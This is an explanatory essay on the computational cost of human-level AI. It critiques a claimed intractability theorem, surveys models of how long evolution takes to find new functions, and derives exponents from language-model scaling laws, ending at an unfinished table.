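Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction gives Ingenia's method whatever source of examples comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and this source may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on it, and then the reduction would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from every source a computer can sample efficiently.

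Demands like this are normal in learning theory. Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard model requires a learner to handle every function in a class and every distribution of examples. A result in that model is about the worst source, while Ingenia needs to learn from only one source.

Guerzhoy also pointed out that the same argument would imply that nobody can train a program to classify images. Suppose the situations are photographs of cats and dogs, and the behaviours are the labels "cat" and "dog". No step of the proof depends on the examples being about human behaviour in general, so it would also imply that no feasible method can reliably beat a coin toss by the required margin at labelling these photographs. Yet by 2014 neural networks could tell cats from dogs with about 99% accuracy.

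The bar is also so low that a trivial program can clear it, although Van Rooij and colleagues say that the AI systems people build in practice do not. Suppose the situations are passages of English text, the behaviours are next words, and 1,000 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary could plausibly come next. Chance is then 2%. A program that always answers "the" is right at least 5% of the time, because about one word in twenty in English is "the". So a program that has learned almost nothing clears the bar by three percentage points. The bar is hard to clear only when the examples look almost random to every feasible method, which is not true of human behaviour.

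Restricting the theorem to the human distribution would not repair it. If there is only one distribution to learn, a fast method certainly exists: ignore the data and print the right program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that there is such a program. Nobody knows how to write it, but that doesn't support their claim, which is that no tractable method can exist. A repaired theorem would have to cover a whole family of distributions that all count as human-like and include some of the hard ones. As Guerzhoy says, this would take a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Proving the result for only a subset of human behaviour would require defining that subset.

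Human abilities could supply hard cases for a learner. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so a person could memorise a secret key and encrypt messages by hand. No feasible learner could predict the encrypted messages from examples. Other people couldn't learn to predict them either, so an AI that failed would be no less human-like.

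The limit K on program length is another gap. In case 2 of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of up to k bits predicts well, but a longer one might. The proof therefore applies to a learner that must succeed whenever a program within its length limit predicts well, even if that program only just fits. But engineers usually train networks much larger than the task needs. Hirahara describes his setting as lying between proper learning, where the answer must have the same form as the hidden rule, and improper learning, where any efficient program is allowed. His result comes fairly close to covering improper learning.

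### The authors' later position

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026. The article doesn't mention Guerzhoy, but it touches on his image example. In a footnote to the preprint, they say that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense", but may predict or imitate it on well-circumscribed tasks. In the preprint's main text, they wrote that AI systems cannot possibly approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that AI systems cannot realistically do so in any reliable domain-general way.

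The theorem doesn't support this distinction between well-circumscribed tasks and general ability, although the position is more plausible and sorting photographs of cats and dogs would presumably count as well circumscribed. The hard problem in the proof has one-bit answers, so it is as narrow as a task can be. If the proof ruled out learning a general ability, it would also rule out learning to answer yes-or-no questions about strings of the same length.

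The 2024 paper argued that the theorem also applies to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. It added that engineers couldn't get around the theorem by modelling human thinking in pieces, since joining feasible pieces in a feasible way would give a feasible method for the whole. That step is valid, but it assumes the whole is infeasible, so it can't help show that it is.

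### How assumptions make learning possible

Guerzhoy's other barrier to repairing the proof is inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some rules over others before it receives any data. Every method that generalises needs some bias, because many rules fit any finite set of examples. In the worst case, the examples come from a rule that the method is unlikely to find because of its bias.

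Suppose someone secretly chooses a set of positions from 1 to 100, and labels every 100-bit string by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets. A guess that is wrong about one position agrees with the right rule on exactly half of all strings, so a near miss looks no better than a random guess. Neural networks usually learn by making many small adjustments that each improve their predictions slightly, and they do badly on this problem when the secret set includes many positions.

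A method that assumes the rule has this form avoids this problem. Each example gives one equation about the secret positions, so a little over 100 examples usually determine them, and solving the equations takes about a million steps. The same method would be very bad at recognising cats. The networks that are good at photographs have a different bias. Many of them look for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture, which helps because a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph.

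A general hardness result therefore leaves open whether a particular method suits a particular source. Van Rooij seems to have allowed for something like this. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, she presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The paper lets Ingenia choose a class of programs, such as neural networks, but the class must include at least simple networks, logical circuits or something equivalent. A method can be biased without excluding any program, though, if it tries the more promising ones first.

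Nobody has proved that the biases of current networks suit all of human behaviour, and the networks' success at predicting text doesn't show that they would match people in unfamiliar situations. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that AI systems often look human-like in casual tests and less so in careful ones. Careful tests are also the best way to find out whether these biases suit human behaviour, since that depends on how well a learning method fits its data, which the theorem doesn't consider.

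### What would follow if the theorem held

Even if someone repaired the proof so that it covered human-like distributions and showed that the effort of learning them grows faster than any polynomial in n, the result would still be asymptotic. Many growth rates are faster than every polynomial, and they have very different consequences for a fixed budget. The table assumes a constant factor of one.

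| Steps needed | Largest n for 10^26 steps |
|---|---|
| 2^n | 86 |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 630 |
| 2^√n | about 7,500 |
| 2^(n^0.1) | about 2 × 10^19 |

NP-hardness doesn't determine which of these rates applies. Even if satisfiability takes exponential time, a reduction that turns a formula with N variables into a learning problem of size n = N^10 only shows that learning takes at least about 2^(n^0.1) steps.

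The first rate would make learning hopeless for situations of more than 86 bits, and at eight bits a letter the words "pass the salt" already exceed that. The last rate, 2^(n^0.1), would hardly be an obstacle. Human eyes send the brain roughly 10^7 bits a second, so a person sees at most about 2.5 × 10^16 bits in 80 years. Even if that whole lifetime counted as one situation, learning would take about 10^13 steps, fewer than it takes to read the input.

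The theorem's threshold for success also makes sense only above a certain size. If d is 2 and a is 1/2, then until n passes 256, case 2 permits a larger advantage over chance than the margin Ingenia needs. Below that size, a program could meet the threshold even in the case where there is supposedly nothing to learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that human abilities have no largest n, because people can in principle produce and understand infinitely many sentences. But people have limited memories and lifespans, so a program could match any person who has ever lived without handling situations beyond some finite size. As with ordinary chess, growth rates alone don't determine what is feasible over a finite range of sizes. The reply would also weaken Guerzhoy's image example, since photographs have a fixed size too, and classifying them successfully doesn't contradict an asymptotic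 theorem. But anyone who defends the theorem as asymptotic has to accept that it doesn't rule out human-like AI at the sizes people handle.

Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argue against the claim that current methods will inevitably produce human-level AI. They say that anyone who makes this claim needs a tractable procedure and a proof that it works. It's fair to ask for strong evidence of inevitability, and AI companies have no such proof. But engineers often succeed with methods whose performance nobody can guarantee, so the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that current methods will fail.

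The theorem can't support a date either. The 2024 paper concludes that AI systems built within the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and van Rooij and Guest write that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. The Sun has about five billion years left. Working out whether learning would take longer requires a specific growth rate, a constant factor and a value of n for human situations, and neither paper derives any of them.

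## Estimating how hard intelligence is to evolve

Evolution produced human minds without a teacher, a plan or a guarantee of success, so we might look to its history for the growth rate, constant and problem size that the learning theorem lacks. Some researchers treat evolution as a search through possible genomes and ask how the effort grows with genome length. Others ignore growth and estimate the total computation done by the nervous systems of every animal in our evolutionary past.

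### Guessing a phrase with and without feedback

A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing the 26 letters of the alphabet, and opens at one phrase. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second will need 26^23 spins on average, or about 10^25 years. Suppose instead that each wheel sticks once it shows the right letter. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) analyses two versions of this task for L wheels and b letters. If the wheels can stick only in a fixed order, opening the lock takes about L · b spins, or ten minutes for the lock above. If any wheel can stick at any time, it takes about b · (ln L + 0.58) spins, or a minute and a half. The number of spins therefore grows exponentially, linearly or logarithmically with L, depending on what feedback the searcher gets.

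*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) answers the objection that life has not had time to evolve because a genome of L genes, each with a one in K chance of improving, would need K^L trials. Evolution can keep an improved liver gene before an improved eye gene appears, so the number of rounds needed is only about K log L. For 20,000 genes and K = 40, Wilf and Ewens calculate about 390 rounds.

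Each round tests every gene that has not yet improved. A gene needs 40 tests on average, so the total is 800,000 tests, which is linear in L. The waiting time grows logarithmically with L when a whole population does the tests in parallel.

The number of rounds also depends on the constant K. Wilf and Ewens get K = 40 by estimating that each gene has 250 new mutations per year and that one in 10,000 is useful. Since the mutation rate is yearly, their 390 rounds are 390 years. They acknowledge that chance eliminates many useful mutations before they spread. By a standard approximation, a mutation with a 1% advantage spreads about 2% of the time. Including this raises K to 2,000 and the number of rounds to about 20,000, not counting the time each mutation takes to spread.

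### A search across flat ground

The opposite assumption is that a half-finished improvement gives no fitness advantage. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models a gene as a sequence of L letters from DNA's four-letter alphabet. A population moves through the possible sequences one mutation at a time until it reaches one that performs some new function. The successful sequences form a "broad peak", which contains every sequence that differs from an ideal sequence in at most a fraction c of its letters. Outside the peak, all sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts without guidance from selection.

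Drift tends to lead away from the peak. Take a gene of 1,000 letters with 500 wrong. Half of all mutations hit a correct letter and spoil it. The other half hit a wrong letter, but only one in three of those corrects it. Harmful mutations are therefore three times as common as corrections. The two balance when 750 letters are wrong, which is also the average for a random sequence. If the peak extends that far (c of at least 3/4), drift finds it in polynomial time. If the peak is narrower, the expected time grows exponentially with L.

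| Width of the peak (c) | Expected steps for L = 100 | Expected steps for L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

Chatterjee and colleagues estimate that bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began. Parallel searches hardly help, since even with 10^24 independent populations, the chance that any of them finds the half-width peak for L = 1,000 in that time is below 10^−26. Scattering many peaks at random through the space doesn't help much either, unless their number is exponential in L and large enough. Recombination, which mixes the genes of different individuals, shortens the search by at most a factor of about L.

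### The exponent of the regeneration process

New genes do appear, so Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a mechanism, called regeneration, that could get around the barrier. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy can change without harming the organism. If the original is only k letters away from a useful new gene, each copy starts a search close to that target. Most copies mutate away from it, but new copies of the original keep appearing.

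The proof is in Chatterjee and colleagues' *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*. Each mutation has at least a 1/(4L) chance of bringing the sequence closer to the target, so the chance that k mutations in a row all do so is at least 1/(4L)^k. After L · (4L)^k searches, the chance that every one has failed is at most e^−L. For a fixed k, this number of searches is polynomial in L, with an exponent of k + 1.

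One of those powers of L comes from requiring near certainty, since a single success takes at most (4L)^k searches on average. The bound is also loose. A sequence has 3L neighbours, and when i letters are wrong, i of those neighbours are closer to the target, so the average is nearer (3L)^k/k!. The table gives both numbers for a gene of 1,000 letters.

| Changes needed (k) | Exponent (k + 1) | Searches for near certainty | Searches per success, on average |
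|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 × 10^6 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 4.5 × 10^6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^9 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.0 × 10^39 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.1 × 10^75 | 1.4 × 10^51 |

These are numbers of searches, and each search has to wait for k mutations. A bacterium miscopies a given letter about twice in ten billion divisions, so three changes to a 1,000-letter gene take about 15 million generations. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even if all 10^40 had started a search for this one gene, the guarantee would cover at most ten changes.

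Growth rates can mislead here, as they did with n^200. At L = 100, drift to the half-width peak takes 74 million steps, even though its time grows exponentially with L. Regeneration from ten changes away takes more than 10^18 searches on average, even though that number grows only polynomially. The two figures are for different targets, so they don't show which method is faster.

Chatterjee and colleagues concede in their supplement that a bound of L^(k+1) "can still be inefficient" and suggest that selection might speed up the search. The press release from their institute, IST Austria's *Tinkering evolution* (2014), less carefully describes polynomial time as the case in which a new function is "realistically achievable". That description is right for a function that needs two or three changes, but not for one that needs twenty.

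### Wilke's objection

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke accepted the mathematics but criticized the assumptions. He pointed out that a modeller can get any search time from logarithmic to exponential by choosing the shape of the fitness landscape, the map from sequences to reproductive success. Which shape is right is an empirical question. Wilke cited experiments and simulations in which sophisticated functions evolved within a few thousand generations, and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. He also called regeneration a tautology, because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed.

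Chatterjee and colleagues at least partly answer these objections. They cite studies of short RNA molecules in which useful sequences are very rare and large regions are flat, so the flat model isn't arbitrary. Their supplement also treats landscapes with a slope. Suppose, in the two-letter version, that selection makes a mutation that corrects a letter 20 times as likely to take hold as one that spoils a letter. The balance point then falls from L/2 wrong letters to L/21, or about 48 in a gene of 1,000, and any peak wider than that is easy to reach. On the charge of tautology, they show that starting close to the target isn't enough without repeated restarts. A single search from a few letters away still has an exponential expected time, because the searches that wander off take so long to return.

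Still, Wilke seems right about the main point. The exponent is k + 1, and k is a fact about biology that the theory takes as given. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest testing the formula by damaging a known gene in k places and measuring how many attempts it takes to recover. The experiment wouldn't show how far apart useful genes normally are, which Wilke regards as the main open problem.

### Evolvable in polynomially many generations

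The computer scientist Leslie Valiant defines evolvability in terms of polynomial growth. In *Evolvability* (2009), he considers rules that produce a response from n conditions, such as a cell's rule for making a protein when certain chemicals are present. A rule's performance is how well its responses match those of an ideal rule, averaged over the conditions the organism meets. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants and selection picks among those that perform well. A class of rules is evolvable if some process of this kind can get within any chosen distance ε of the ideal, using a population size and number of generations that are polynomial in n and 1/ε. His later talk *Biological Evolution as a Form of Learning* (2013) describes the aim as separating the classes that can evolve with "polynomially bounded resources" from those that can't.

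This test can prove that some things won't evolve, such as the hidden parity rules from the previous section, where near misses have no advantage for selection to act on. It is much less useful for showing what will evolve. At one generation a year, animals with nervous systems have had somewhat under 10^9 generations. In that time, a process that takes n² generations to handle n conditions could handle about 32,000, one that takes n³ could handle about 1,000, and one that takes n^6 only about 30.

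The polynomial may also depend on a quantity that is itself exponential. In *Satisfiability and Evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues show that a trait depending on n genes in any combination can take over a sexually reproducing population in polynomially many generations, even if its advantage is small. The number of generations is polynomial in n and in the inverse of the trait's initial frequency. If half the population starts with the trait, that inverse is 2. If only one combination of 100 genes produces it, the inverse is 2^100, or about 10^30.

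### Genes, letters, neurons or synapses

None of these models covers the evolution of a brain. Suppose someone claimed that finding a human-level mind takes n² steps, with a constant factor of one. To estimate the number of steps, we would still have to choose what n measures, and several quantities in a human could serve. The budget in the table is the yardstick of 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Measure of size | n | n² steps | n³ steps | Largest exponent within the budget |
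|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 2 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^12 | 6.2 |
| Letters in the genome | 3 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^18 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.8 |
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 7.4 × 10^21 | 6.4 × 10^32 | 2.4 |
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^28 | 10^42 | 1.9 |

A quadratic search in the length of the genome would take less than a ten-millionth of the budget. The search would exceed the budget if it were instead quadratic in the number of synapses, the connections between neurons (20 times the budget), or cubic in the length of the genome (54 times the budget).

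Genome length looks like a better measure of problem size for evolution than the number of synapses, because mutation and selection act on the genome. The human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits and couldn't list 10^14 synapses one by one, so most of the detail in the synapses must come from growth and learning. Genome length is an imperfect measure, though, because much of the genome has no known function, and some lungfish have genomes more than ten times as long as ours. A quadratic law in genome length would make a lungfish at least a hundred times harder to evolve than a person. For someone training an artificial network, the number of connections is the more natural choice, because training adjusts them.

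A constant factor of one is also unrealistic, because each step in an evolutionary search is a trial of a whole creature. A very simple simulation needs 1,000 operations per neuron per second, so simulating a human-sized brain of 10^11 neurons for one second takes 10^14 operations. If every trial in the quadratic genome search lasted one second, the search would take about 10^33 operations, two million times the budget.

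### Adding up the neurons

The alternative is to estimate the total directly. Shulman and Bostrom were examining the argument that, since blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers should be able to do it as well. One version says that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the process, and they worked out what that would take:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, makes 10^24 neurons.
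2. Another factor of ten covers the other animals, for 10^25 neurons in all.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a billion years of activity is enough.
4. Simulating one neuron takes anything from about one operation a second, for models that lump neurons together, to about 10^10 for detailed models of a cell's parts.

They conclude that repeating the process within a year would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The upper figure follows from the inputs. The lower one should apparently be 10^34, because fitting 10^9 years of 10^25 neurons into one year takes that many operations a second even at one operation per neuron per simulated second. Bostrom used the same range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

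A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the published range comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in a 2020 report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons. She estimated that all our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations, a figure she called the "evolution anchor". This is towards the lower end of the published range and about 2 × 10^14 times the yardstick.

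None of this requires a growth law or a measure of size. The uncertainty is how much of evolution's work an engineer could skip. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know".

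| Saving | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| 10^5 | 3 × 10^33 to 3 × 10^46 |
| 10^10 | 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^41 |
| 10^25 | 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^26 |

The whole range falls within the yardstick with the largest saving, but none of it does with the second largest. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be small if abstract puzzles are enough and enormous if the creatures need realistic physics. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that savings would be large enough for the argument to work, and they were comparing the total with a 2011 supercomputer that ran at 10^16 operations a second.

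### What gradients save

In a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed more specific ways an engineer might beat evolution. He thought that judging a creature's fitness in an hour of well-designed tests instead of a lifetime might save five orders of magnitude, and that choosing mutations better might save a few more. Using gradients was the largest saving on his list.

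A neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters, which play roughly the role of synapses. Measuring how a small change in each of N parameters affects performance takes about N runs of the network if the parameters are changed one at a time. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, works backwards through a single run and finds all N effects using about as much computation as a few runs. Together, these effects form the gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter at once. Christiano estimated that this reduces the computation needed by up to a factor proportional to N, and thought the reduction could be ten orders of magnitude in the case of evolution.

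Using gradients instead of single mutations would cut a search from N² steps to about N, lowering the exponent by one. For 10^14 synapses, the search would take about 10^14 steps instead of 10^28. No plausible improvement in hardware would speed it up as much.

That is the most a gradient can save, and there are two reasons to expect less. First, the gradient is zero on Chatterjee and colleagues' flat ground and almost useless for a parity rule. Second, sexual reproduction lets evolution test many mutations in new combinations every generation, rather than strictly one at a time. David MacKay calculated that, in a simple model, a species with G genes can gain information up to about √G times as fast with sex as without it. Christiano's factor may therefore include some savings that evolution had already made.

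Christiano thought there was more than a 1% chance that, with enough motivation, a clean theory of evolution would have made the project practical even in 2014. Another reader replied that computing power might not be the obstacle, because nobody knew how to design a series of tests that would reward general intelligence over specialised tricks.

### Why one success cannot fix an exponent

Many growth laws are consistent with the direct estimate. If evolution used 10^41 operations and the human genome has n = 3 × 10^9 letters, then a polynomial law must satisfy c · n^k = 10^41, which is one equation with two unknowns. An exponent of 2 fits if c is about 10^22, an exponent of 3 fits if c is about 4 × 10^12, and an exponent of about 4.3 fits if c = 1. An exponential law with a small enough growth factor fits just as well, so the estimate doesn't establish whether growth is polynomial or exponential.

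More species would give more equations, but unreliable ones. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago. If effort has accumulated steadily for a billion years, evolving humans took 0.6% more effort than evolving the common ancestor of the two lineages. In the human lineage, the brain grew from perhaps 30 billion neurons, like a chimpanzee's, to 86 billion. Fitting a power law to those two points gives an exponent of about 0.006, which would mean that a brain with ten times as many neurons takes 1.4% more effort. If we measure problem size by genome length instead, we can't fit an exponent, because the length barely changed.

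The result is absurd because almost all the effort went into parts that both species share. Measuring an exponent properly would take many separate searches for targets of different sizes, all starting from the same point, with a record of how much effort each one took. Earth's history doesn't provide this. The effort evolution used also isn't a reliable measure of the effort the task needs. It could be far too high if selection mostly favored other traits, or far too low if evolution was lucky.

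### The planets where nobody is counting

Luck is also a problem for the direct estimate. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, observers find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, because the planets where it failed have no observers. The neuron count therefore estimates the computation needed for one successful run. If only one run in a million succeeds, an engineer should expect to need a million runs, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to 10^47.

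Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers in a suitable group, such as evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours is no evidence that it evolves often. The self-indication assumption adds that we should favour theories that imply more observers like us. This makes the theory that intelligence evolves easily up to 10^1000 times more credible, regardless of the fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some will object to settling an empirical question almost by reasoning alone.

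Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence has to come from events that our existence didn't require, such as the evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants are other examples. This evidence counts against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal takes extraordinary luck. It doesn't address the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited, or the final stage from clever animal to human, which has happened only once.

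The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests that intelligence required only a few successive "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than the planet remains habitable. If there are n such steps, then among the rare planets that complete them all within their habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is (t/T)^n. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and has perhaps 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, and with 20 steps about 1% would.

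The limit applies to the number of steps, not their difficulty. Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years both seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour.

The difficulty of evolving intelligence can matter more than everything else in the estimate. Suppose three hard steps followed the first nervous systems, each with an average wait of 10^12 years. The chance of completing all three within a billion years is about one in six billion, so repeating billion-year runs until one succeeded would take about 6 × 10^50 operations on Cotra's figure. But the sun's lifetime doesn't limit a simulation, so a single run could continue until the third step was complete. That would take 3 × 10^12 years of simulated time and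 about 3 × 10^44 operations. The 10^12-year wait is invented, and Earth's record would look much the same if the wait were 10^15 years.

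## The exponent in the cost of training language models

Nobody can rerun evolution with targets of different sizes, but researchers have done something close to it with language models. They have trained hundreds of models from scratch, with different amounts of computation, and measured how well each one predicts text. These experiments give an exponent of about 20 by one common measure.

### Test loss

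A language model takes a text as input and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The test loss is the average of these losses over text the model was not trained on, measured in nats. A model with a loss of 6 nats typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a model with a loss of 3 nats about 1 in 20. Giving 50,000 tokens equal probability results in a loss of 10.8 nats.

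Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computation, the test loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050.

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28. The trend impressed people because it was smooth over many orders of magnitude. Developers could predict how much better a model would get before paying to train it.

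### Ord's 20th power

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, worked out what the small exponent implies in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025):

1. Define accuracy as a = 1/L, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy.
2. The loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so accuracy is proportional to C^(1/20).
3. Solving for the computation gives C = k · a^20, for some constant k.
4. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

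The same steps give an exponent of about 11 for the amount of data and 13 for the number of parameters. Ord acknowledged that this is polynomial growth, which computer scientists roughly equate with tractability. But he said they do this partly because the exponents they encounter are rarely higher than 3, and that a problem with exponents like these "would rarely be considered tractable".

The table applies the 2020 law to a series of halvings.

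| Test loss (nats) | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 1.5 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 0.75 | 8 × 10^30 |

The yardstick budget of 5 × 10^26 operations is enough for the third row, but the fourth would take about 17,000 times as many. Ord made a similar point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that developers had halved the error once by using a million times more computation and could halve it again with another millionfold increase, but that "probably it's game over" at the halving after that.

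The factor of a million is uncertain because Kaplan and colleagues also reported exponents of 0.054, from a theoretical prediction, and 0.057, from a fit without a correction for batch size. With these exponents, halving the loss would take about 380,000 or 190,000 times as much computation. All three factors are very large, so Ord's argument still holds.

### Why scaling paid anyway

Companies made so much progress despite the steeply growing cost, Ord argues, because they started out spending far less than they could afford. By his figures, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 operations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as many as the model before. People such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei saw that a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the benefits could be worth far more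 than the cost, since such systems might eventually do much of the work that people do.

Ord added that financial returns may rise much faster than accuracy. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, a company can keep training new models until it runs out of power, chips or data.

An exponent of 20 is also less alarming here than in a search over a thousand items, because accuracy varies over a much smaller range. The best loss that anyone thinks possible is only about a factor of six below the loss from blind guessing. Raising accuracy by half takes 1.5^20, or about 3,300, times as much computation. That would turn a $10,000 experiment into a $33 million one, which a company can afford.

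### The floor under the loss

No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing isn't fully predictable. If a sentence is equally likely to continue with "tea" or "coffee", the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one half, and the loss on that word is 0.69 nats. The average of this unavoidable loss over all text is the lowest average loss any model can reach.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law had to level off somewhere, and guessed very roughly that it would do so at 1.7 nats. They also imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3 nats to 2, a reduction of a third. With two nats of noise added, the same improvement takes the loss from 5 to 4, a reduction of only a fifth. They concluded that the distance from the noise floor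 would be "a more meaningful performance metric".

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor in their formula. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The floor E came out at 1.69 nats, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The A term is the loss from having too small a model, and the B term is the loss from training it on too little text.

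An exponent for the computation follows in a few lines. Training takes about 6ND operations. When a developer splits the computation between N and D in the best way, the A and B terms stay in a fixed proportion, so both are proportional to x = L − E, the loss above the floor. N is then proportional to x^(−1/α) and D to x^(−1/β). Multiplying them gives

C ∝ (1/x)^(1/α + 1/β).

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the same relation with x in terms of C, as x proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, C is proportional to 1/x raised to the power 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much computation.

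In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points by reading positions and colours off a published graph, and found that the formula didn't match them. Hoffmann and colleagues had mistakenly averaged the errors of their fit instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version even worse. The published margins of error were also too narrow, since margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected exponents are 0.348 and 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third fit, for a different collection of web text, in which both exponents are 0.353.

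The last two columns of this table are calculations from the published exponents.

| Fit | Floor (nats) | α and β | Power | Computation per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | – | 20 | 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34, 0.28 | 6.5 | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348, 0.366 | 5.6 | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.353, 0.353 | 5.7 | 51 times |

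Raising both corrected exponents by their standard error of 0.02 changes the factor of 49 to 40, and lowering both changes it to 62. The factor by which computation must grow for each halving therefore falls from a million to roughly fifty, mostly because "halving" now refers to a different quantity. A power of 5.6 is still high by the standards of computer science, although it is lower than the n^7 that chemists have accepted since 1989.

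The power might also come down. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results in which both exponents would be 1/2, and encourage developers to look for methods that raise them. With both at 1/2, the power would be 4, so a halving would take 16 times as much computation.

### The same formula without subtracting the floor

Ord noticed that the graph of loss against computation in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper curves where a power law would be straight, and took this as a sign that the scaling is even worse than the 20th power. He is right about total loss, because accuracy in his sense can't exceed 1/E. The computation needed goes to infinity as accuracy approaches that limit, so it grows faster than any polynomial.

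It also means that the exponent for total loss depends on the loss at which someone measures it. The corrected formula gives a local exponent of about 14 at a loss of 3 nats, 20 at 2.5 nats and 61 at 2 nats. Kaplan and colleagues used different data, so the comparison is rough, but their exponent of 20 seems consistent with fitting a straight line to a gentle curve in that region.

The loss above the floor seems the better measure, and not only because its exponent is lower. Imagine a perfect judge who knows how likely people and the model each are to write any given text. The judge reads a passage that a person wrote and must decide which of them wrote it. Each token adds evidence, and the average amount per token is exactly the loss above the floor. So when that loss halves, the judge needs a passage twice as long to be equally sure. The table shows the corrected formula's results for the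 amounts of computation that Ord lists and for the yardstick. These are not the measured losses of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which their developers trained on other data.

| Operations | Total loss | Loss above the floor | Tokens the judge needs for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
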